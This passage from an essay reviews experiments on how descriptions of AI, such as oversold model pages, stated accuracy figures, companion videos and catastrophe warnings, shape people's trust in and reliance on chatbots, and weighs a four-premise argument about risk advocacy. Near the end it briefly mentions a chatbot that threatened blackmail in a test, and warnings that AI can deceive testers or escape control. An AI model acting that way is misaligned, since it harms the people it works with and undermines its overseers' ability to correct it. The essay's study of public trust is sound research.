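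In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 Americans one of six language models. Three were from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and each company's set had a weak, a middling and a strong model, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5. A web page introduced the model by name and release year, scored its reasoning, speed and creativity from 1 to 4, and compared it with the company's other models. A third of participants saw the page for the model they were about to use, a third (the *oversold* group) saw the page for a stronger model, and a third (the *undersold* group) saw the page for a weaker one.

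Everyone then worked with their model on three tasks. They recreated a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny phrases to fit strings of letters, such as "Prolific Users Get Tired" for PUGT. The best entry in each task won $10.

| | Oversold | Accurately described | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model people really used | Weakest or middle | Any of the three | Middle or strongest |
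| Perceived intelligence before use (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |
| Expected usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Similarity of the invented phrases to the model's wording (0–1) | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| How far the model met expectations on that task (1–3) | 2.06 | 1.98 | 2.37 |

### What people expect before they start

Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence 0.67 points higher than the undersold group did, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0009). But most of the gap came from the undersold group's low ratings. The oversold group rated the model only 0.13 points higher than people who had read an accurate page did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

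This matters because the worry about risk advocacy is that it raises people's opinion of AI. People may already expect so much from a famous chatbot that praise adds little. But the comparison is a weak test of praise, because a third of the accurately described group had also seen the strongest model's page. Nobody had used a model yet, so only the page could have made a difference, and it would have been more informative to compare everyone who saw the strongest model's page with everyone who saw the middle one's.

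There is some doubt about the ratings because Morabito and colleagues describe participants as answering the first questionnaire before they saw the page about the model. In that order, the page could not have influenced their answers. But the researchers elsewhere treat the answers as a response to the page, and such a large gap would be a strange coincidence if the page had no influence, so the reported order is probably a mistake.

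Older experiments found that people expect AI to help them even when there is no AI. These experiments borrow the idea of the placebo, a dummy pill that makes patients feel better because they expect it to. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI would read their stress levels through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles accordingly, but nothing adjusted the puzzles. In the second of two experiments, 75 people attempted 40 puzzles with the imaginary AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with its help and 21.1 without, but solved about 24 each time (61.2% and 60.8%).

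Even so, a description does not always raise expectations. In the first experiment, where 255 people each did only one version of the task, the same story about a webcam made no clear difference. A simpler story, about a system that made puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after successes, did raise expectations.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues tried to lower expectations instead in *AI enhances our performance* (2023). They had 64 people identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, sometimes with supposed help from an AI that adjusted the pace. Half the participants read that the AI had improved earlier users' performance and was "reliable". The other half read that it had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, and that it was "unreliable" and "risky".

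Both groups were optimistic about the AI, with no clear difference between them. On average, participants put their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. Whichever description they had read, they were actually slightly faster (by 7 milliseconds) and slightly more accurate (90.1% against 89.4%) with the sham system on. Only 27 of the 64 said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, so the experiment may understate the effect of a convincing description.

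An online follow-up suggests that some people had not absorbed the negative description. All 90 participants read it, but about half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. Those participants still expected to be faster with the AI, though less so than the others (60.7 against 70.1 on a scale where 50 means no difference), and they no longer expected to get more letters right.

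These placebo experiments are a reason to doubt that a passing message changes people's expectations much in either direction. If many people stay optimistic after reading that a particular AI makes its users worse at the task, an article about AI in general may not change their expectations much either. But the experiments measured how well people thought they would do with an AI's help, and the AI gave them no answers to accept or reject.

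### Autopilot and other names

Carmakers had a similar problem a few years before ChatGPT appeared. Some cars can steer, brake and keep their distance from the vehicle in front, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. A survey by the American motoring organisation AAA found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. AAA's *What's In A Name* (2018) reports that everyday conditions such as poor lane markings and stationary vehicles could give the systems serious trouble in AAA's own tests.

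The survey doesn't show that the names caused the mistake, because people could also have picked it up from advertisements or news stories about self-driving cars. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, tested this more directly by introducing a driving system under two invented names. As New Jersey 101.5's *AAA study drivers too willing to abandon responsibility to technology* describes, half of the 90 participants learned about "AutonoDrive", with an emphasis on its capabilities and the driver's convenience, and the other half learned about "DriveAssist", with an emphasis on its limitations and the driver's responsibility. Participants answered questions about the system before and after driving with it.

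AAA (2020) concluded that information stressing a system's capabilities and playing down its limitations can inflate people's expectations of what it can do. The name and the information changed together, so the experiment cannot show how much the name mattered. Part of the difference may also have arisen because the DriveAssist group learned something useful about the system's limits.

The case gives some support to the claim that everyday language about a machine affects what people think it can do. But unlike a name on a dashboard, which describes the machine the driver is about to use, a warning about superintelligence describes a whole technology, including systems that nobody has built. Also, a driver who expects too much of the car may still watch the road.

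### Whether people accept more answers

The clearest evidence that a description can change how people use a machine's answers also predates ChatGPT. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, participants read about the two people, made a prediction, saw a computer model's prediction and could then change their own. Some participants read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases.

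Everyone saw identical predictions. To do this without lying, the researchers built four models that had the stated accuracies on earlier cases but made the same predictions for all 40 dates in the experiment. Apart from chance, any difference in how often people followed the predictions must therefore have come from the stated accuracy.

People who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its predictions more often than people who read 60%, 70% or no figure. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched, which is a clear effect for a single percentage. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

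Participants saw the accuracy figure again next to every prediction, which probably made the effect stronger than it would be in daily life. Someone who reads an article about AI in the morning gets no such reminder when they ask an AI about ibuprofen that evening.

Yin and colleagues counted every switch to the model's prediction, whether that prediction was right or wrong. Unless a high accuracy figure also makes people better at spotting the model's mistakes, they will adopt more of its wrong predictions as well as more of its right ones. This added overreliance can still leave people better off.

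Suppose a person gets 70 of 100 dates right, the model gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 38 dates, with the model right on 24 and the person right on 14. Suppose also that a higher stated accuracy makes the person switch to the model's answer in 45% of disagreements instead of 30%, regardless of who is right. The person then corrects 3.6 more mistakes and abandons 2.1 more right answers, so overreliance increases even though the person ends up with 1.5 more right answers overall.

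In a follow-up, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), people did the same task but also saw how confident the model was in each prediction. Higher confidence made them think the predictions were more likely to be right, but had no reliable effect on how often they followed the model. The model's stated accuracy affected both. So whether the third premise holds can depend on what changed people's beliefs, even within the same experiment.

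People may also trust a machine more simply because they see an accuracy figure. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) studied how people detect deception with a machine's help. Any accuracy figure raised trust in the machine's predictions, even 50%, and trust fell only slightly as the figure dropped from 87% to 50%. This is hard to reconcile with the speed-dating experiment, in which people trusted the model no more with a figure of 60% than with no figure. Perhaps any number sounds scientific in some settings, but the difference may instead come from the task.

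Descriptions without numbers seem to have had less effect on behaviour. The companion video mentioned in the discussion of uneven abilities comes from *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as potential companions.

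On a seven-point scale, people who had watched the companion video rated language models' cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, at 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. Across all 40 mental capacities in the questionnaire, including emotions and bodily feelings, the averages were 2.76 and 2.40. Yet the companion group reported the least trust in the models' outputs (4.31), and the tool group reported the most (4.77). This suggests that crediting AI with more thought is not enough to make people trust its answers.

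The tool video may have raised trust because it covered what language models are good for, which is more relevant to users than whether the models have intentions. The companion video also led people to attribute more emotion to the models, and in the quiz about country populations, people who attributed feelings to ChatGPT followed its advice less.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues tested reliance directly. They took a new sample of 604 people, showed the same videos to some and no video to the rest, and gave everyone eight obscure factual questions with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. One question was whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and, independently, half contradicted themselves, for example by stating that diving there was possible and then that the authorities had banned it.

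The videos didn't significantly change how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The rate was 76.6% after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% with no video. People agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (79.7%) than when it was right (70.7%), though that difference could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suspect that participants already held some of the same misconceptions. Participants didn't give an answer before seeing Theta's, so the results don't show whom Theta persuaded and who would have made the same mistake alone.

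The one exception was that people who had watched the machine video agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups. They were no less willing to accept the consistent answers, so the video seems to have made them better at noticing bad reasoning rather than more suspicious of every answer. Half of the self-contradictory answers were right, however, so noticing bad reasoning was not the same as noticing wrong answers.

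The similar agreement rates are weaker evidence against the third premise than they appear. The companion video raised ratings of cognitive ability by about 9% of the scale. If the correlation in the population quiz were causal, each point on a 100-point scale would increase switching by 0.31 percentage points, so people who saw the video would switch about 2.7 percentage points more often when they disagreed with Theta. If they disagreed at first on about half of the questions, overall agreement would rise by about 1.4 percentage points. Agreement in the companion group was 1.5 percentage points above the average of the other groups. With 604 people, a difference that small cannot be distinguished from zero, so the experiment makes a large effect unlikely but cannot exclude a small one.

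The experiment by Morabito and colleagues appears to show a much larger effect on behaviour. On the task of inventing phrases, the oversold group's entries were about twice as similar to the model's wording as the undersold group's (0.32 against 0.17). The oversold group also sent more messages, which were shorter and more often orders such as "Try again", while the undersold group tended to build on the model's suggestions.

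But the two groups also differed in which models they used. The oversold group used the weakest or middle model, while the undersold group used the middle or strongest one. People may have ordered the AI to try again just because a weak model kept producing poor jokes. The analysis of wording doesn't compare people who used the same model after reading different descriptions, which would be a fair comparison.

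The similarity measure also has a problem, because it compares a person's entry with the model's whole message. Someone who copied one phrase from a list of ten would get a low score, while someone who copied the same phrase from a one-phrase reply would get a nearly perfect one. Differences in how the models laid out their replies could therefore have produced some of the gap. On the job application, where most people's messages stayed close to the model's draft, the groups did not differ significantly.

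Even if overselling did cause the copying, that would not show overreliance, because a joke has no wrong answer. Morabito and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted false statements from the model. They had GPT-5 rate the quality of the finished work and found that it depended on which model people actually used (p = 0.0006), but they found no detectable effect of the description (p = 0.276). GPT-5's scores agreed only modestly with human raters' scores, but the human raters agreed no better with one another.

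That result is less reassuring for medical questions than for jokes. As Morabito and colleagues point out, when a person and a model write something together, the model writes much of the text whatever the person thinks of it. But when someone only accepts or rejects advice, that decision determines whether they end up with the right answer. A description that made people less careful might not harm a job application but could still lead someone to take the wrong dose of ibuprofen.

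### After people have tried the system

A description of an AI influences people less once they have seen how well the AI performs. Halfway through the speed-dating experiment, participants learned that the model had been right about 80% of the first 20 dates. The stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switching before this feedback but only 1.4% after it.

Two further experiments tested whether people go on believing a claim that their experience contradicts. In one, 757 people read that a model was either 60% or 90% accurate. After they learned that it had been right only 55% of the time, the claim no longer detectably affected how often they followed the model's advice. When the model had been right every time, the claim still had an effect. The other experiment, with 1,042 people, used claims of 50% and 90%. With that wider gap, the claim still had an effect even after people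 had seen the model do badly.

This feedback was much clearer than what chatbot users normally get, because participants saw exact scores for the model and themselves. A first impression might therefore last longer outside the laboratory. In the puzzle experiments, Kosch and colleagues found that even after finishing, people still wrongly thought they had done better with the imaginary AI.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* mainly claims that first impressions persist in this way. After the three tasks, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised its own, so the gap narrowed. Morabito and colleagues conclude that it did not close completely. But they report tests only of the ratings before use and the size of the changes, not of the remaining gap, which may be too small to distinguish from zero.

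There is still some reason to think the descriptions had a lasting influence. The oversold group had weaker models on average, so it should have finished with lower ratings if people had judged only by performance. If it finished level with the undersold group or slightly above it, something other than performance kept its ratings from being lower. That could be the description, or people may find it hard to tell a strong model from a weak one in a short session.

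The second explanation has some support. How much people changed their opinion of a model depended on whether it had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it, and was not related to the quality of the work they produced with it. Someone who expects little and gets a mediocre answer may be more impressed than someone who expects a lot and gets a good one. Raising expectations can therefore backfire, which would limit how long a warning could make people think highly of their own chatbot.

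In the study with Theta, people who had watched the companion video rated language models' cognitive capacities lower if they had already worked through the factual questions (5.41 on the seven-point scale) than if they had not (5.83). The tool group showed a similar drop. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, so participants had more reason to be disappointed than most users of a real chatbot.

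People's starting opinions had also fallen. Participants in November 2024 rated the same cognitive capacities 5.58 on average, while those in August 2025 rated them 5.22, although the models had improved during those nine months. Chen and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity may explain the drop. If so, public opinion of AI's abilities does not simply rise as AI improves or as people talk about it more.

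Morabito and colleagues found that the web page influenced the ratings of frequent and infrequent chatbot users to a similar degree, although their study of 162 people could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Accuracy figures, praise and warnings

Across these experiments, stating an AI's accuracy affected behaviour more clearly than praising it in general terms or describing it as a companion. This contrast is only suggestive, because the tasks were very different and no one appears to have compared the two approaches in a single experiment. But there is good reason to expect it, since people deciding whether to follow a prediction want to know how often such predictions are right. They can get that directly from a percentage, whereas they have to work out what "state of the art" or "a good companion" implies for the question they are asking.

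The speed-dating participants had an accuracy figure for the task itself, which made the second premise of the four-premise argument unnecessary. They did not have to infer from the model's skill at something else that it would be good at predicting romance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people follow a system more when they expect it to be right, but warnings about catastrophe rarely create an expectation about a specific task. A reader who learns that AI may escape human control, or that it has solved famous problems in mathematics, does not learn how often a chatbot is right about drug interactions.

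Such warnings are more like the videos or the web page, and in some ways weaker. Participants in those experiments used a language model within minutes of reading or hearing about language models. A warning is usually about AI in general or future systems, and its readers may not open a chatbot until much later. It therefore probably has less effect than an accuracy figure on how many wrong answers they accept, and it could have none. A warning that quoted an impressive test score in medicine could have a larger effect, because readers could easily mistake the score for the accuracy of their own chatbot's medical advice.

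Warnings also differ from most of these descriptions because they make claims about what AI wants. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023), people talked to the same conversational AI after reading that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Those who thought it cared about them also rated it as more trustworthy and better at its job. This result compares people by the motive they perceived rather than the one they read about, so some may have seen a caring motive because they already liked the AI. But if beliefs about motives do affect how competent an AI seems, a warning that AI may turn against people could lower readers' opinion of a chatbot's answers.

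## Whether fear of AI offsets belief in its power

People who warn of an AI catastrophe want to alarm their audience, and alarm could make that audience more careful. The last premise of the four-premise argument is that this alarm does not cancel the extra reliance that comes from thinking AI is powerful. If the premise is false, someone who reads that AI may escape human control will accept no more wrong answers from it about ibuprofen than they otherwise would, even if the warning convinces them that it is powerful.

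Two older ideas in psychology lead to different predictions. The first is that people who feel a technology is dangerous also think worse of it in other respects. The second is that people judge several qualities of an adviser separately, so a warning can raise their opinion of one quality while lowering their opinion of the rest.

### How alarm affects other judgements

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people often judge a technology by their overall feeling about it, a shortcut they called the *affect heuristic* ("affect" is psychologists' word for feeling). Someone who dislikes nuclear power will tend to rate its risks as high and its benefits as low, even though a technology can be both dangerous and useful.

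In one study, 213 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits, and then rated both again. One text described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning any benefits. After students read it, their average rating of the risks fell from 7.48 to 6.61, but their average rating of the benefits also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02.

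Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Across the three technologies, people who read about high risks lowered their rating of the benefits by about one point. If warnings about AI work the same way, they should make people see less benefit in AI, and perhaps trust it less.

But benefit and ability are different, so a reader could decide that AI does society no good and still think it knows a lot about drugs. The text about nuclear risks also described reactors failing unpredictably, whereas warnings about AI often describe a technology that succeeds too well. The experiments don't show what happens when a text both frightens people and praises the technology. They also don't establish that feelings cause the effect. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may simply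 take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

Another of the original experiments suggests that people rely more on feelings when they are in a hurry. Finucane and colleagues had 54 Australian students rate 23 hazards, such as cars and pesticides, and gave about half of the students only about five seconds per rating. The average correlation between a student's ratings of risk and benefit was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a borderline statistically significant difference. If the difference is real, alarm might protect someone who wants a quick answer about a headache more than someone who has time to think. That would be useful because people in a hurry are also less likely to check the answer.

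### Ability, benevolence and integrity

To explain why one person at work trusts another, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, divided trustworthiness into three qualities. *Ability* is skill in a particular area. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. These correspond roughly to performance, purpose and process, Lee and See's three bases of trust in machines.

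Mayer and colleagues argue that each quality can vary independently, and that a lack of any one can undermine trust. Their example is an employee looking for a mentor. A manager may be brilliant and honest but have no particular attachment to the employee, who would then hesitate to confess a mistake. A kind manager who doesn't know how the company works could damage the employee's career by telling the wrong person about the mistake.

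On Mayer and colleagues' model, a warning that AI can deceive the people testing it may raise readers' estimate of its ability while giving them reason to doubt its benevolence and integrity. The affect heuristic suggests instead that the bad feeling the warning causes would lower their opinion of all three.

The effect on trust would then depend on what the reader wants from AI. Someone who asks whether Colombia or Germany has more people mainly needs an adviser who knows the answer, since the adviser would gain little by misleading them. Someone who wants a diagnosis also needs the adviser to pay attention to their case and admit uncertainty. Benevolence probably matters most for personal advice, such as whether to leave a partner, because the user cannot look up the right answer and an adviser with its own agenda could influence them without their noticing.

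The table uses invented figures to show how much this could matter. In this example, a warning raises a reader's rating of AI's ability by 10 points out of 100 and lowers their ratings of its benevolence and integrity by 10 points each. Trust is a weighted average of the three ratings, and the weights depend on the request.

| Request | Weight on ability | Weight on benevolence and integrity together | Change in trust |
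|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | 80% | 20% | +6 points |
| A diagnosis | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Personal advice | 20% | 80% | −6 points |

The same warning makes this reader trust AI more on facts and less on personal advice, so the fourth premise could hold for one kind of request and fail for another. Treating trust as a weighted average may also make the premise look stronger than it is. If lacking one quality can destroy trust, a reader convinced that AI lies will not believe what it says about populations either, however much they think it knows.

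The ibuprofen question is partly a request for a fact and partly for personal advice. The general rule is in many medical texts, but the right answer also depends on the person's tablets and kidneys.

Americans seem to want more than skill from AI in healthcare. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, in which 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. People were generally open to AI doing medical work but largely wanted a human to review it, and about half expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors. Some of the discomfort may still come from doubts about AI's ability. And the survey was about AI in professional healthcare, which is different from asking a chatbot at home.

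For factual questions, the quiz about country populations gives a rough idea of how large an offset could be. People followed ChatGPT's advice more if they rated it more intelligent, and less if they rated it more capable of feelings. If both links are causal, a warning that raised the intelligence rating by 10 points and the feelings rating by 3 would not change how much people followed the advice. But the estimate for feelings is very imprecise, and believing that AI can feel happiness or guilt differs from believing that it has hostile aims.

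### Whether people who fear AI trust it less

People who see AI as dangerous tend to trust it less. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Respondents rated how much they agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that it might harm them personally, other Americans or future generations. They also rated how much they trusted chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. The correlation between the two sets of answers was −0.43, so each accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other.

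This is some evidence against the fourth premise, but the survey can't show that fear lowers trust, because people who already distrust AI may find warnings about it easier to believe. Only one of the four risk statements was about extinction, and someone who expects AI to harm them personally may be thinking of bad advice.

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Students who thought AI's effect on society was mainly positive trusted ChatGPT most, averaging 3.55 on a five-point scale. Those who saw both good and bad effects averaged 3.02, and those with a negative view averaged 3.10.

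The only reliable difference in scores was between students with a positive view and those with a mixed one. If fear steadily reduced trust, students with a negative view should have scored lowest, but there were only about ten of them, so their average is too uncertain to rank against the other groups' averages. The students' most common concerns were fraud and plagiarism, privacy, and bias, which have little to do with catastrophe.

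The same survey supports the idea that both ability and integrity matter, since the strongest predictor of trust was how expert ChatGPT seemed, followed by how ethically it seemed to behave. In an interview, one student called ChatGPT's humanlike way of talking "absolutely terrifying" and contrasted it with Siri, Apple's older voice assistant, which was just "clumsy". The student was frightened by a skill Siri lacked, but was unsure whether ChatGPT's information came from credible sources.

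In a much larger study, *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected almost 11,800 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. Software scored each answer for warmth, which is close to benevolence, and for competence. People whose answers scored higher on warmth or competence trusted AI more and were more willing to adopt it. Warmth and competence were each linked to trust about as strongly as how often people used AI.

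Two of the comparisons are relevant to warnings. People who compared AI to a god trusted it more, which is what critics of risk advocacy might fear. But Cheng and colleagues' examples describe a being that knows everything, not one that threatens anybody. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, although the software scored their answers, on average, as portraying AI as competent. A thief is closer to the AI that risk advocates describe, because it is capable but not well-meaning.

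These two results come from small groups, as only 141 answers involved a god and 57 a thief. The scoring software was also crude and counted "It grinds my gears" as a warm description. Because people gave their comparison and their level of trust in the same survey, the study cannot show which influenced the other.

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports an experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. In spring 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,491 Americans to read three short news items about either AI or other science. After each item, participants rated their reactions, including how much they trusted the advance and how afraid and how excited it made them. In all three subjects, people who read about AI trusted the advance less than people who read about other science. The researchers estimated how much of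 each gap was linked to fear.

| Subject | AI item | Other item | Gap in trust (standard deviations) | Part linked to fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Medicine | Detecting cervical cancer from images | A treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Relationships | Romance with chatbots | Brain chemistry of love | 1.22 | 0.13 |

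Fear accounts for 16% of the trust gap in language, 10% in relationships and 7% in medicine, where its share is too small to distinguish from zero. In medicine, people trusted the AI advance less mainly because it excited them less. Fear's small effect on trust gives the fourth premise some support, particularly for health questions.

But none of these items was a warning, so an article about extinction might produce much more fear and a larger fall in trust. The items also differed in ways unrelated to AI, and people may find a chatbot romance less appealing than a study of brain chemistry for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. The last column of the table relies on correlations because the researchers did not assign fear at random.

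In the German experiment described earlier, fear also lowered readers' trust in a chatbot only slightly. The surveys clearly link fear with distrust, but experiments have not yet shown that frightening people makes them much more distrustful. None of these studies measured how many wrong answers people accepted.

### Worry and use in 2026

Many Americans worry about AI and use it anyway. Pew figures from June 2026 show that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier (TechSpot, *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*). In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern was rising among young adults. Young adults are also the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves (McClain, 2026, *How opinions and use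 of AI differ by age*).

The people who worry about AI and the people who use it overlap. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 16% think AI will benefit society, then at least 33% of adults, or two thirds of users, must use chatbots without expecting that benefit, even if every optimist is a user. Some of them may be undecided rather than afraid, but their low hopes for AI don't stop them from using it.

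Fear may still restrain the use of AI, because use might have grown faster without it, as another invented example shows.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who worry about AI | 40% | 50% |
| Use among people who worry | 25% | 41% |
| Use among everyone else | 38% | 57% |
| Use among all adults | 33% | 49% |

Worry about AI and use of it both rise, yet in each year people who worry are less likely to use it. Use grows among both worried and unworried people because chatbots improve, phones include them and employers expect staff to try them. If worry fully explains the gap between the two groups, 57% of adults would have used AI in the later year had nobody worried, instead of 49%.

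Pollsters could check for this pattern by reporting AI use separately for people who worry and people who don't. Following the same people for several years would be more informative, because it would show whether those who become worried use AI less. Even then, something else, such as losing a job to automation, might change both their opinion of AI and how often they use it.

People can use a chatbot without relying on its answers, and they choose which tasks to use it for. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that only 8% of adults said they were asking chatbots about the election, far below the share who use chatbots at all. This could reflect caution about politics, but many people may not have been looking for election information anywhere.

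### Fear of future AI and doubt about today's answer

People can worry about AI and still use it, partly because the worry is often about something other than the answer they are reading. Someone may fear what AI will become by 2035 and still treat the chatbot on their phone as a reference book. Someone else may dismiss talk of extinction but be better protected against a wrong answer about ibuprofen, because they once caught a chatbot inventing a source and now check every dose.

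Some fears depend on AI being good at what it does. Park reports that young adults worry that AI will take jobs. Expecting to lose their job to AI gives a trainee pharmacist no reason to doubt its answers about painkillers. Hou and colleagues' experiment fits this distinction between fearing AI and doubting its answers, since readers of the "Doomsday" packet became much gloomier about AI's effect on society without clearly changing their expectations of AI doctors and teachers.

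Doubt about particular answers seems to come from knowing how chatbots go wrong. One student Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up the references it gave and found that they didn't exist. In the survey, students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT somewhat less than those who didn't or weren't sure (3.06 against 3.35). But students who used it more than once a week trusted it more than less frequent users did (3.43 against 2.85), so experience alone doesn't seem to make people doubtful. Students who trust ChatGPT may simply use it more.

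Warnings about what current systems have done can connect the two kinds of worry. A reader who learns that a chatbot threatened to blackmail someone in a test may wonder about the one on their phone. But suspecting a chatbot of bad intentions doesn't help much in telling which of its answers are wrong, because an error about ibuprofen is much more likely to be an ordinary mistake than an attempt to deceive. The reader may reject right and wrong answers alike.

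The offset may also weaken with time. A reader's alarm at a warning could fade within a day while the belief that AI is extraordinarily powerful remains, so less fear would offset that belief when the reader later asks about a headache. Experiments that measure trust a few minutes after people read an article would miss this. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for a quick factual question asked some time after the warning, and least plausible for personal advice sought while the reader is still frightened.

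## When relying more on AI is justified

Even if all four premises are true, relying more on AI might help people, as it did in the invented speed-dating example, where the model was more accurate than the person. Checking the AI's answers improves on them only if the person can tell a good answer from a bad one, so "uncritical" reliance isn't always a fault.

Suppose someone would get 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions about medicines right alone, and an AI gets 85 right. If they check every AI answer, they correct half of its 15 errors but also change a tenth of its 85 right answers to wrong ones. They fix 7.5 answers and spoil 8.5, so they end with 84 right, one fewer than if they had accepted every AI answer.

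| What the user does | Right answers | Wrong AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 60 | 0 |
| Accepts every answer | 85 | 15 |
| Checks, catching half of the errors and overturning a tenth of the right answers | 84 | 7.5 |
| Checks against a good source, catching 80% of the errors and overturning 2% of the right answers | 95.3 | 3 |

The user in the third row overrelies half as often as the one who accepts everything, but gets one fewer question right. Counting only the wrong answers people accept would not show this, just as the overall acceptance rate did not show the harm from general suspicion in the earlier 100-question example.

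In general, if the AI is right with probability $p$, and a user overturns a share $c$ of its wrong answers and a share $f$ of its right ones, checking helps when

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Checking the answers of an AI that is right 85% of the time improves accuracy only if the user is at least 5.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. The user in the third row is only 5 times as likely. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 19, so checking gets harder to do well as AI improves.

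A hunch is not nearly good enough for checking an AI's answers. If users are right 60% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and they go with their own opinion whenever the two disagree, they overturn 60% of the AI's wrong answers but also 40% of its right ones. Their accuracy is then 60%, the same as without the AI. A useful check needs information the user did not already have, such as the leaflet in the medicine box or a pharmacist's opinion.

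Whether relying on AI is justified also depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A wrong "yes, you can take ibuprofen" might damage someone's kidneys, while a wrong "no" might only leave them with a headache. So checking every "yes" could be worthwhile even if it lowered the total number of right answers.

### When people can overrule a better AI

Experiments often produce the pattern in the third row. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks this down further. When the human was better, the combination gained 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI was better, it lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone. *From Augmentation to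 Symbiosis* (2026) describes a case in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. The researchers suspected that people who were bad at the task were also bad at judging when to trust the AI.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found that people lose accuracy by rejecting correct AI advice. They analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with someone, the person adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

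By standing firm so often, people got fewer answers right than if they had accepted the AI's answer every time it disagreed. Per 100 cases, the AI disagreed correctly in about 21 and wrongly in about 13. People corrected roughly 7 mistakes and abandoned 3 right answers, for a net gain of 4 or 5. If they had always accepted the AI's answer, they would have corrected 21 mistakes and abandoned 13 right answers, for a net gain of 8.

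These people were far less willing to change their answers than participants in the quiz about country populations, who switched to ChatGPT's answer more than half the time whether it was right or wrong. Some were dermatologists looking at skin lesions, who had better reason to trust their own judgement than someone guessing whether Colombia has more people than Germany. We can't assume that people in general rely on AI too much, or too little.

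Instead of giving people AI advice, Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. The tie-breakers rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers, while people who received its advice rejected 80%. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the tie-breakers also accepted 71% of the AI's correct answers. However, it requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases and works badly when people are hardly better than chance at the task.

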